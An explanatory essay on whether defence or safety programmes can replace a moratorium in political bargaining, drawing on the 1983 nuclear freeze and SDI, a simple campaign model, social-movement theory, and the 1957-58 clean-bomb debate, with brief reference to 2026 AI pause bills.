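# Can defence or safety programmes substitute for a moratorium in political bargaining?

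## What does it mean for a programme to replace a moratorium?

On 16 March 1983 the United States House of Representatives spent 13 hours debating a nuclear freeze, a joint American and Soviet halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons. It then postponed the final vote until the following month, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Nuclear freeze*. On 23 March, President Ronald Reagan went on television to argue against a freeze and to promise research into a shield against Soviet missiles. The House still passed the freeze resolution on 4 May, by 278 votes to 149, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*.

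Typically, people who fear a technology ask for a halt, and the government or the firms that build the technology offer work on protection or safety instead. Saying that the programme "replaced" the halt can mean either that people stopped asking for the halt or that the programme lowered the danger about as much as the halt would have. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the other.

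### Limits and programmes

A moratorium is a halt, usually temporary, on developing, testing or deploying a technology. To be workable, it must specify what it covers, which acts must stop and for how long. A simple example is the nine-month halt on American nuclear tests that Congress attached to an energy and water spending act in 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) noted that the United States had still not resumed testing 17 years later.

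A freeze is a mutual halt at existing levels. Randall Forsberg, the defence analyst who introduced the American freeze campaign's founding text, asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft built mainly to deliver them, as Santese (2023) recounts in *The SDI*. The much looser House resolution called on American and Soviet negotiators to pursue a freeze and decide when and how to reach one, and it left out submarines. Politicians also use "freeze" and "moratorium" interchangeably. Reagan called a Soviet pledge to stop deploying one type of missile "a moratorium, or freeze", although only one side had made it.

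A defence programme is a publicly backed effort to weaken an attack or limit its effects. Examples include missile defence, civil defence (such as shelters and evacuation plans) and the repair of software flaws that an attacker could exploit. A safety programme consists of research or rules that aim to make the technology itself less dangerous while development continues, by changing the technology or how its owners handle it. Missile defence, by contrast, tries to intercept a missile that remains as destructive as before.

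Much of the evidence on these bargains concerns nuclear weapons. A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. A missile carries it to the target, and one missile may carry several warheads; the Soviet SS-20 had three. Designers set off test explosions to find out whether a warhead works and what it does. A test in the open air throws up radioactive material that later comes down as fallout, sometimes far away. Public concern about fallout was one reason President John F. Kennedy pressed for a test ban. A test deep underground normally keeps most of that material in the rock.

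Deterrence by retaliation means threatening to strike back so hard that no enemy finds it worth attacking. Reagan defined deterrence similarly in his *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, 1983). Once an enemy has launched its missiles, retaliation saves nobody at home, which gave the idea of a missile shield much of its appeal.

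### Substitute, price or condition

A programme can enter the bargaining over a limit in three ways.

A government can offer a programme as a substitute for a moratorium. Reagan's 1983 address is the clearest example. He told viewers that a nuclear freeze would make the country "less, not more, secure", and later in the speech he proposed a missile defence programme.

A programme can be a side payment, something that supporters of a limit give its opponents in return for their accepting the limit. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, agreed to back a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water if four conditions, called "safeguards", were met. One was a vigorous programme of underground tests.

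A programme can also be a condition for starting or ending a limit. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors of an earlier bill wanted a moratorium on AI data centres to allow time for federal safeguards, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. A condition can also start a halt. Sanders's office recalled that OpenAI and Meta had said they would stop development if their systems advanced beyond their ability to run them safely, and complained that neither company had taken meaningful steps to follow through.

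Someone who offers a programme as a substitute for a limit succeeds if no limit is adopted, while someone who concedes a programme in exchange for a limit succeeds if one is. When the programme is a condition for lifting a moratorium, much depends on how the condition is drafted. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill under which the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its required safety rules in place. The pause would continue indefinitely if Congress never funded the department, and would end early if the department rushed out weak rules. Both sides would therefore have reason to fight over hiring and rule-writing long after the bill had passed.

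A programme offered to win support for a moratorium can also become a substitute for it in practice, whatever it is called. The Congressional Research Service warned that opponents of a test ban might insist on safeguards so extensive that the treaty's own supporters would no longer think it worth having.

Politicians may offer programmes instead of trying to win the argument because, according to the Congressional Research Service, debate often fails to change votes, while bargaining often succeeds. Senators can't easily compromise on whether a rival will cheat, but they can easily compromise on a budget for detecting cheating. A senator who expects cheating can secure a larger share of that budget without changing her mind about anything.

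### Two effects, and how to tell them apart

A programme's political effect is its effect on the demand for a limit. This can be seen in votes, polls, the strength of a campaign and a rival's willingness to sign an agreement. Offering a programme may weaken the demand or strengthen it. The programme's protective effect is its effect on the danger that led to the demand.

A programme can have either effect without the other. The Center for History and New Media, in *Primary Sources*, credits the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's shield research, with dissuading many people from supporting the freeze. It also notes that by the end of the century the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without producing an operable system. The test-ban safeguards of 1999 had neither effect. Supporters attached six safeguards to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would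 prohibit all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and the package failed with it. The other two cases in the table are invented.

| | Lowers the danger | Does not lower the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Moves votes, opinion or a rival | Safety rules that persuade Congress to lift an AI pause, and that also work | SDI, as the Center for History and New Media describes it |
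| Moves nobody | A software repair that shuts attackers out and that the public never hears about | The six test-ban safeguards of 1999 |

It is hard to prove that a programme had a political effect. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, and in May 1983, six weeks after Reagan's speech, it passed one by a margin of 129. This does not show that the offer of a shield made the freeze more popular, because an election fell between the two votes. A week before the speech, Edward Markey, a leading sponsor, was already predicting victory because, he said, many members who had opposed the freeze in 1982 had since lost their seats. Separating the effect of the speech from that of the election would require polls with the same question before and after the speech, or places and groups that the offer reached unequally.

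A vote is also weaker evidence of demand when the person casting it gives up little. Thomas O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, called the freeze an "easy vote" because the resolution bound nobody, and Representative Les Aspin said that he and many colleagues would vote for both the freeze and nuclear arms. Money, elections and treaty signatures are better measures of demand because they require some sacrifice.

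Evidence of a protective effect is technical. For a shield, it would include trials against targets that behave as a real attacker's would, an estimate of how many warheads would still get through, and an assessment of what the attacker would build in response. For a safety programme, it would include the technology's failure rates before and after the programme, preferably from someone other than the developer. Spending is not evidence of protection, as the $60 billion suggests.

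But it is fairer to compare the programme with the limit it displaced, and limits fail too. By Reagan's count, the Soviet Union had about 800 warheads on its intermediate-range missiles around the time it pledged to stop deploying the SS-20, more than 1,200 by the following August, and 1,300 by the night of his speech. If those figures are right, that moratorium had little protective effect, and even a mediocre defence could have matched it.

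The two effects also differ in timing. Reagan conceded in the address that the task might not be finished before the end of the century. Voters could respond to the promise the next morning, but it would be years before anyone could check whether the shield worked, and by then the vote on the freeze would be long over.

### Who bargains, and with what

An American president can negotiate a treaty, sign it or refuse to, veto a bill, and order a research programme on his own authority, as Reagan did that night. He can also decline to act. The day after the House vote, Reagan said the resolution was not "an answer to arms control that I can responsibly support" (Reagan Library, 1983). NZPA-Reuter, in *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, predicted that the Senate would probably not pass the resolution and that Reagan would almost certainly veto it if it did. But a president cannot easily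 bind his successors. Senator Joseph Biden argued in the 1999 debate that safeguards a president announces are only statements of policy, whereas conditions the Senate writes into its approval of a treaty bind every later president.

Congress controls funding, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. That is 67 if all 100 vote, so 34 opponents can block it. Treaty supporters make concessions because the last few votes they need belong to senators who do not much want the treaty. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban by 80 to 19. Congress passed the 1992 testing moratorium as an ordinary law, which needs simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature.

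The AI pause bills would also have to pass Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 seats to 44 in the incoming Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. That is short of the 60 senators usually needed to end debate on a bill, and well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that President Donald Trump had resisted calls for greater oversight of AI. An AI treaty would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it.

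Senators who doubt a treaty look to the armed forces and the weapons laboratories for reassurance, though neither has a vote. In 1999 General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the chiefs supported the test ban "with the safeguards package", which strongly implied that they would not support it otherwise. The laboratories can vouch, or decline to vouch, that old warheads will work without tests. In return they want modern facilities and enough interesting work to keep their scientists, both of which the 1963 safeguards gave them. AI companies are in a roughly similar position today because they know most about their own systems, though their staff do not always side with management. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind both publicly endorsed Sanders's bill, and the engineer added that he did not speak for his employer.

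A movement can collect signatures, win votes and embarrass a government, but nobody can make a deal on its behalf. By early 1982 freeze activists had collected 500,000 signatures in 20 states and as many again in California, Reagan's home state. That November, by the campaign's own figures, the freeze won about 60% of the 19 million votes cast in state and local referendums. No leader could have promised Reagan that those voters would drop the freeze in exchange for a shield, so a government making an offer to a movement has to persuade its supporters one at a time. When a government does this by adopting the movement's language or aims, so that supporters feel answered although their demand has not been met, this is usually called co-optation.

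A rival state decides whether to sign a moratorium, whether to comply with it, and whether to accept the monitoring that would reveal cheating. The 1963 test ban treaty did not ban underground tests because the negotiators in Moscow could not agree on how to monitor them. A rival also has to judge the programme itself, and may see it quite differently from how voters at home do. Reagan acknowledged this in his 1983 address on missile defence, saying that defences combined with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy".

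## Why can the promise of a programme weaken the demand for a limit?

Campaigning takes time and money and may well fail, so people who want a limit on a technology have to decide whether it is worth campaigning for. The offer of a programme can change their decision long before the programme protects anyone. A small model illustrates how this happens, though its numbers are invented and do not estimate any real campaign.

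### A model of the decision to campaign

Suppose that a limit is worth V to its supporters. A campaign wins the limit with probability p and costs the supporters c. The government also offers a programme, which the supporters believe is worth v. They expect the programme to continue if the campaign fails and the limit to replace it if the campaign succeeds.

If they stay at home, they have v. If they campaign, they get V with probability p and v with probability 1 − p, and they pay c either way. Campaigning is the better choice only if

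p(V − v) > c

Suppose V is 10, p is 0.3 and c is 2. Without a programme, v is zero and the left side is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so the supporters campaign. If the government then announces a programme that the supporters believe is worth 4, the left side falls to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and they stop. They still think the limit is more than twice as good as the programme, but a 30% chance of gaining the difference no longer justifies campaigning.

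The campaign stops once v exceeds V − c/p, which is 3.33 here, so the programme's sponsor can end the campaign by offering about a third of what the limit is worth. Ending a stronger campaign takes a larger offer. If p were 0.5, the threshold would be 6.

Whether supporters campaign depends on what they believe the programme is worth, even if they are wrong. Suppose it is worth only 1. Supporters who knew this would campaign, because the expected gain of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 would outweigh the effort. Supporters who believe it is worth 4 don't campaign and end up with 1, when campaigning would have left them with 1.7 on average.

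| Situation (c = 2 throughout) | V | v | p | p(V − v) | Do they campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| They believe the programme is worth 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | No |
| They know it is worth 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | Yes |
| The programme makes the danger vivid | 14 | 4 | 0.3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Trusting supporters leave and the sceptics remain | 10 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.8 | No |

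In the fourth row, the programme has reminded people of their fear, so the limit is now worth 14 to them. The campaign resumes even though they value the programme as much as before. Civil defence is the obvious candidate for this effect, since instructions for surviving an attack make people imagine one. A small rise in V is enough, because with v at 4 the campaign resumes whenever V is above 10.67.

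Unlike the other rows, the last one allows supporters to disagree about the programme. Some trust it and stop campaigning. The smaller campaign that remains is less likely to win, so even people who think the programme is worthless may give up. A programme can therefore end a campaign without convincing most of its members.

All of this assumes that people see the programme as an alternative to the limit. If they expect to keep the programme whether or not they win the limit, and value the limit just as highly alongside it, v no longer affects their decision and they campaign whenever pV > c. A sponsor who wants to stop a campaign therefore has to present the programme as a better way to achieve the same goal, as Reagan did when he argued against the freeze and for missile defence in one speech.

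### Symbolic reassurance

Governments can sometimes raise v with little effort, because a speech or a statute may be enough to create a belief. The American political scientist Murray Edelman developed a theory about this in the 1960s. Writers often explained one group's political success by the "apathy" of its opponents. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), Edelman pointed out that apathy is a state of mind, whereas outsiders can observe quiescence (people not protesting). He set out to identify the conditions that accompany quiescence, using the regulation of American business as his example.

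He continued the argument in a chapter of the same name in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), which the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in Econlib's *A must read* (2010). Edelman distinguished small organised groups, which have precise information and want specific, tangible things, from a large unorganised public, which has vague information and responds to signs that somebody has a threat under control. A regulatory law can satisfy both by giving the public something that seems to deal with the problem and giving the industry the licences, prices or mergers it wanted. Edelman thought the industry could then take more than it could have without the law, because the public had stopped worrying.

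One of Edelman's examples was the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters. It stressed broadcasters' duty to the public most strongly in the decisions that let ownership become more concentrated. Edelman also held that the most publicised parts of a regulatory law tend to have the least effect on who gets what.

On Edelman's account, a defence programme would end a demand for arms limits if the announcement reassured voters while the armed services and their contractors received the funding. Edelman suggested that his conditions applied to public policy in any field, but his evidence came from business regulation.

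His theory also explains quiescence too easily. People stop protesting when a symbol reassures them, but also when they get what they wanted, grow tired or lose hope, and these cases look much the same from outside. If a large public responds mainly to symbols of safety, it is also hard to see why half a million Californians signed freeze petitions.

Kling described Elizabeth Warren's role in a new American agency for consumer finance as symbolic reassurance. A reader asked why financial firms were fighting her if the agency under her would be an empty symbol. That question is a good test of whether any programme is more than symbolic, because its opponents often know what they would lose from it. The test is imperfect, though. Another reader replied that the firms might only be pretending to fight, and a firm may also welcome a programme that works.

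### Pre-emption and co-optation

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He judged their success by whether they won new advantages and whether they won acceptance. Officials can grant either one without the other. Gamson called it pre-emption when officials make concessions but keep the group out of decisions, and co-optation when they let the group in but concede nothing of substance (Suh, 2012, *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*).

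This definition is narrower than the common meaning of "co-optation", which is taking over a movement's language or aims. The claim that SDI co-opted the freeze campaign relies on the broader meaning.

Pre-emption raises v, because supporters have received something. Co-optation in Gamson's sense works mostly through the other two quantities in the model. It makes organising harder and victory less likely, even if nobody has changed their mind about the limit. A campaign leader who joins an advisory committee has less time to organise rallies, and she has to persuade her followers to fight officials whom she now meets every month.

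In *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* (1975), Edelman argued that officials and low-status groups can present such dealings as joint policymaking or as a conflict, and that the language of joint policymaking produces quiescence. American governments have many appointed seats to offer. Amenta, Caren and colleagues note in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (2010) that representatives of protest organisations there are far more likely to be appointed to an agency or commission than to win an election.

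Scholars disagree about whether gaining a seat counts as a defeat. According to Goldstone (2004), Gamson considered the move from outsider to accepted participant a form of success, even for a movement that achieved none of its policy goals. Amenta and colleagues report that later researchers have largely abandoned or modified his categories. A movement with very ambitious aims can fail by its own standard and still win a great deal for the people it represents. It can also win only a one-off symbolic benefit, which a government grants mainly to reassure voters and bystanders.

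Suh describes one argument that partial success weakens a movement. Western women's movements gained access to policymaking and helped bring about many laws on gender. Bush, writing in 1992, called this "failure through success" because it blunted the movement while leaving the underlying cause of inequality in place. But other researchers have found that success gives activists confidence and attracts more people. In the model, if a concession raises v to 4 but also persuades supporters that officials can be moved, so that p rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the result is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the campaign continues.

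Which effect is stronger seems to depend largely on how activists interpret what happened to them. Some take a defeat as proof that the cause is hopeless, and others as a lesson for next time. Suh concludes that searching for one general model of movement outcomes is futile, which is a fair reason to be cautious about the model above.

### Voluntary action that forestalls regulation

Economists have studied a similar bargain between companies and the people who might lobby to regulate them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treated lobbying as a kind of market entry. Consumers can enter politics to demand regulation, but doing so is costly, so companies can keep them out by voluntarily cutting pollution enough that lobbying is no longer worth the cost.

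In the textbook version of entry deterrence, an established company keeps a rival out by making entry unprofitable, for example by building enough capacity to flood the market. Here the companies instead invest more than they otherwise would in making their potential opponents better off. This deters lobbying because consumers who already have cleaner air have less to gain from a political fight. The logic is the same as that of V − v in the campaign model, except that the companies have to deliver a real benefit.

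Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this argument with data on toxic chemical releases. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less. This fits the model's prediction that a sponsor has to offer more when the campaign is stronger. It is also the best evidence for any of these theories that a programme meant to prevent a limit can reduce the danger.

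But the finding shows only that companies respond to the threat of regulation, not that their pollution cuts dissuaded anyone from lobbying. Membership of conservation groups may also reflect the threat of a boycott, since a group that can lobby a legislature can usually organise one too. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons for companies to cut pollution voluntarily, including deterring boycotts, avoiding future liability and attracting fewer inspections. Some companies may want tighter standards because these would hurt their rivals more.

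A government may also offer a programme because a limit is already politically impossible. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) considered schemes in which governments offer firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. Lyon suggested that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already ruled out an environmental tax, in which case the programme did not cause the tax to fail. The same could be true whenever a government announces a programme and a limit then fails. To show that the programme was responsible, a historian would have to show that the limit had a real chance beforehand.

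### Side payments and linked issues

With a side payment, the programme goes to people who oppose the limit. A senator might think a test ban would do 3 units of harm and a new weapons laboratory 5 units of good. She would vote against the ban on its own but for the two together. Tying separate questions together like this is called issue linkage. It works when the parties care about different things, so that each can give way on the question it cares less about.

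Supporters of a limit gain from such a deal as long as the concessions don't weaken the limit too much. Suppose that concessions raise the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 but add so many exceptions that the limit is worth 3 instead of 10. The expected value is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which still covers the cost of campaigning but is less than the 0.3 × 10 = 3 that supporters could expect without concessions. They would do better to refuse the deal, even though it would look like progress to outsiders because a limit would be likely to pass.

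Opponents of a limit can also use linkage. Coalitions for a halt usually contain people with different motives, so a programme can weaken the coalition by satisfying only some of them. A legislator who backed a halt because her constituents were frightened may accept shelters instead, particularly if a local firm builds them. A colleague who backed it to save money would still want the halt, but would have lost her support.

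### The commitment problem

A senator who trades her vote for a laboratory will still be in the Senate when the next budget comes up, so she can retaliate if the money doesn't arrive. A movement that accepts a programme and stops campaigning has no such leverage over the government.

In the model, while the campaign could return at a cost of 2, the sponsor had to keep the campaign's supporters believing that the programme was worth at least 3.33. Once the campaign has dissolved, its staff find other jobs, its mailing lists go out of date and its volunteers lose touch. If restarting would cost 3 or more, the sponsor can break its promise without bringing the campaign back. Even if the government cancels the programme altogether, supporters can expect to gain at most 0.3 × 10 = 3 from restarting.

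Supporters who expect this will discount the promise. If they believe that a programme worth 4 has only a 50% chance of surviving, it is worth 2 to them, so they keep campaigning, which is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The commitment problem therefore also hurts sponsors who intend to deliver, because they cannot prove that they will.

Timing makes the problem worse. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the law and carrying it out. Protest has most influence at the first stage, but lasting benefits depend on how secure the last stage is. A movement is therefore likely to be weakest when officials should be keeping the promises they made while it was strongest.

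A dissolved movement can sometimes revive. The American women's movement declined after women won the vote in 1920 and was almost invisible between 1945 and 1960. But activists kept their networks and sense of identity alive, which Suh credits with helping the revival of the 1960s. This gives campaigners some hope, but few governments will worry about political pressure that could take 40 years to return.

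Three arrangements can reduce the problem:

- Money already appropriated. If a legislature votes several years of funding before the campaign stands down, a later government has to take the money back openly. This guards against cancellation but not against failure.
- An outside judge. Someone who doesn't work for the sponsor can check whether the danger has fallen, which narrows the gap between a believed value of 4 and a real value of 1. The judge needs access to the technology and a source of income that the sponsor can't cut off.
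- A limit that returns automatically. A law can suspend the limit instead of abandoning it, so that it takes effect on a fixed date unless the judge certifies the programme.

An automatic limit is the strongest of these because supporters no longer have to rebuild a campaign when the programme disappoints them. Instead, the sponsor has to deliver or persuade the legislature to repeal the limit in public. Making a programme the condition for lifting a moratorium goes further because the limit is in force from the start, as it would be under the AI pause bills of 2026. A sponsor who wants to avoid a limit will resist this condition for the same reason, and a government facing a weak campaign has little reason to agree to any of the three.

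### The case for accepting the programme

Supporters can settle for a programme without having been fooled. If the programme really is worth 4, supporters who accept it get 4. Without the offer, they would have fought a campaign with an average return of 3 at a cost of 2, leaving them with 1. The opponents are also better off, because they avoid a limit they dislike. Both sides can therefore reasonably prefer a moderately good programme now to a 30% chance of a limit that supporters would value more.

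Social Security may be an example. In the early 1930s, the Townsend movement in the United States campaigned for pensions for the elderly. Its plan failed, but the Roosevelt government responded to the cause with the Social Security Act of 1935, which, as Suh notes, provided benefits to the wider public. The movement would look like a failure if judged only by the fate of its bill.

Sponsors may also have honest reasons for what they offer. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions the idea that pollution can be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case a company that cleans up also saves money. Such a company doesn't need the threat of regulation to keep its promise, so the commitment problem largely disappears. Similarly, officials who believe in a shield will probably keep working on it after the protests end.

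But if the true value is 1, supporters who stay at home lose just as much whether the sponsor lied or was too optimistic. An optimistic sponsor may even be more dangerous to them, because an optimist is likely to be more convincing.

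## Did promises of cleaner and safer bombs hold off a test ban?

A government can usually fund safety research and keep a moratorium at the same time. Nuclear testing was an exception, because weapons scientists said they had to test more bombs to make them cleaner or safer. If they were right, a test ban would also end this work. American scientists argued in 1957 that they needed tests to reduce fallout, and in the early 1990s that they needed them to prevent accidents. Both times, the United States stopped testing within two years.

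### The clean bomb

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). In 1954 fallout from a 15-megaton American test, 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death. President Dwight Eisenhower took a personal interest in stopping the tests, partly because of how they made the United States look. He complained to his National Security Council that year that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

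By June 1957 American negotiators in London were proposing a temporary halt to H-bomb tests. On 24 June three physicists from the University of California, Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, met Eisenhower with Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made and tested American bombs. The physicists said that the United States already knew how to build an H-bomb with 95% less fallout, and that further work would make the fallout "essentially negligible". They strongly implied that this would take another four or five years of tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957).

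An H-bomb uses fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, to set off fusion, the joining of light ones. Most of the dangerous fallout comes from the split atoms, so designers can make a bomb cleaner by getting more of its energy from fusion. But they still need a fission explosion to start the fusion. A 15-megaton bomb that produced only 5% of the debris of an all-fission bomb of the same size would still release as much debris as 50 Hiroshima bombs.

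Eisenhower seems to have believed most of what he heard. Two days later he told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. But he also said he would still try to negotiate a test ban on strict conditions, although it might slow work on the clean bomb. At the meeting he had suggested sharing the technology with the Soviet Union. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would not be a good idea. Eisenhower's suggestion made sense, though, because Americans had the most to gain from cleaner Soviet bombs.

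The New York Times thought that a 96% clean bomb changed the world balance of power. The Washington Post welcomed the news but didn't want it to delay an agreement on tests. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the local branch of the Federation of American Scientists at Los Alamos, the older of the two American weapons laboratories. The branch, which had more than 50 members, regretted that the three physicists' views could be seen as "an oblique attack" on the American proposals in London. It argued that better bombs were insignificant compared with a lower risk of war.

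### What the promise was worth

Weapons designers knew about the drawbacks of clean bombs. Herbert York, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, where Teller worked, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. Livermore's design weighed six tons and the Los Alamos design more than eight, and both were much too big for the missiles the armed services were planning. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had warned that a cleaner bomb would also be weaker. Strauss ignored the warning, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb.

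Physics also limited how clean an explosion could be, because fusion releases neutrons that make the surrounding soil, air and water radioactive even if the bomb itself is perfectly clean. In *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, the physicist Hans Bethe told James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, that the main military use for a clean bomb was a ground-level explosion against a hard target. In that case the soil alone would produce at least 1% of the radioactivity of an all-fission bomb of the same power, so there was little practical reason to make the bomb any cleaner than that. For a 15-megaton bomb, 1% is still as much radioactivity as ten Hiroshima bombs would produce. Teller had named Livermore's Harold Brown as the person who knew most about clean weapons, and Brown told Bethe he was very sceptical that anyone could build a completely clean one.

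Meanwhile Livermore was working on an H-bomb small and light enough to fit in the narrow nose of a missile. Its designers saved weight by using more fission, which greatly increased the fallout. The AEC planned to demonstrate a clean bomb in the Pacific in 1958, but the demonstration never took place. The device weighed ten tons, and the scientists intended to surround it with lead and paraffin to keep its neutrons from making the sea radioactive. No country is known to have built an H-bomb that needs no fission.

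Clean bombs also had a civilian selling point. In 1957 the AEC set up Project Plowshare to find industrial uses for nuclear explosions, such as mining, digging canals and producing natural gas. Livermore scientists had already imagined using 520 nuclear blasts to dig a canal through the Negev desert, according to Nautilus' *Edward Teller Tried to Move Mountains with Nuclear Bombs*. That September the AEC set off a 1.7-kiloton bomb underground in Nevada without releasing any radiation into the air. Distillations says this test made many more schemes possible. In *Memorandum for Eisenhower From Cutler*, Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, urged the president to think of the harbours, mines and oil that clean explosions could open up.

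Plowshare made a test ban harder to design. American officials noted in a paper from around 1960, since published by the State Department, that early experiments could use chemical explosives or obsolete bombs, but profitable ones would need the most advanced H-bomb designs. A ban that let countries dig canals with nuclear explosives would therefore also let them improve their weapons. Bethe knew of no peaceful use for a clean bomb and did not think the mere possibility of one justified further tests. Plowshare eventually dug a large crater in Nevada, but it never dug a canal.

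### Why testing stopped in 1958 anyway

Eisenhower had been hearing mostly from people who built bombs. On 29 October 1957, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the physicist Isidor Rabi brought him the findings of a scientific advisory committee. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that Rabi told him it had been "a great mistake" to accept the views of Teller and Lawrence.

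Rabi wanted the president to consider a test halt and a missile defence together. His committee believed that Soviet warheads had a flaw shared with early American ones. Exploding a 100-kiloton bomb at high altitude within several miles of an incoming warhead would make the warhead go off too early and with little force. The Soviets seemed certain to discover the flaw if they kept testing. The defence therefore depended on a test halt, unlike the clean bomb, which required further testing.

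Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions. Eisenhower worried about how to explain such a sudden reversal to the public and American allies, but he recalled that he had often said a country with a lead should agree to stop to freeze its advantage. Rabi made clear that he was asking only for a study.

After Sputnik, Eisenhower gave his science advisers a more powerful committee of their own, headed by Killian. A working group under Bethe reported in March 1958. It had been asked only whether the United States could monitor a ban and what each side would lose technically by stopping tests, according to a Killian letter described in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The American losses included lighter H-bombs for missiles, cheap small weapons for the battlefield and low-yield clean weapons. The clean bomb was now one of several losses that the president could compare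 with those of the Soviets. In April Killian's committee concluded that a halt would preserve an American technical lead for a few years, and that the United States would otherwise lose it.

The committee therefore argued for stopping tests on military grounds. It did not share the protesters' main worry, and some of its members had opposed Teller for years. But it could challenge the weapons laboratories on technical questions, which neither the protesters nor Secretary of State John Foster Dulles could easily do.

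In the terms of the campaign model, the clean bomb programme was also worth close to zero to many of the protesters it would have had to satisfy. People who feared fallout wanted less of it now, but the physicists were offering cleaner bombs only after several more years of tests. Other protesters had never cared mainly about fallout. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, wanted a test ban chiefly because it might lead to disarmament, which a cleaner bomb did nothing to advance.

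At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests unilaterally, which put Washington under great pressure. In April a group of outside advisers, mostly retired generals and bankers, agreed that the United States had to show its devotion to peace through concrete actions, as Dulles reported in a letter to Eisenhower (State Department, 1958). By June Dulles wanted to keep the option of suspending tests after that summer's Pacific series, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958).

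That summer Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Lawrence was among the American delegates, and Bethe was surprised that he was willing to accept a ban. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries carried out some last tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

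At most, the promise of a clean bomb delayed the moratorium. Fourteen months passed between the physicists' visit and Eisenhower's offer, and in that time he approved the large Pacific test series of 1958, as Strauss recorded in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957). But the physicists were not responsible for the whole delay. After their visit, the West still agreed in principle to a two-year halt, on condition that both sides also stopped making material for bombs. The London talks broke down in September largely over that condition. Rabi thought even this delay was harmful, because it gave the Soviets time to test an H-bomb warhead.

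### Small safety experiments, and the end of the moratorium

American weapons scientists found a way to study safety during the moratorium. In most warheads, ordinary explosive surrounds the nuclear core and has to go off evenly to produce a nuclear explosion. In a plane crash it might go off at a single point, and designers want to be sure that this won't set off the core. Scientists at Los Alamos doubted that some of the laboratory's warheads were safe in this respect. With Eisenhower's secret approval, they ran 35 underground experiments in 1960 and 1961, using so little nuclear material that the fission released less energy than a pound of high explosive.

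These "hydronuclear" experiments are good evidence that some safety work could continue under a halt. They could not have produced a clean bomb, however, and the Soviets had no way to check how small the experiments were, so they might easily have mistaken them for cheating.

Research on how to detect secret tests raised the same problem. The administration wanted to set off nuclear explosions underground to learn how to tell a test from an earthquake. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* shows that by 1960 it feared the Soviets would walk out and claim that the Americans were not serious. Other government officials advised using only chemical explosives for the time being. They wrote that it would be unfortunate if research meant to make a treaty possible caused weapons testing to resume.

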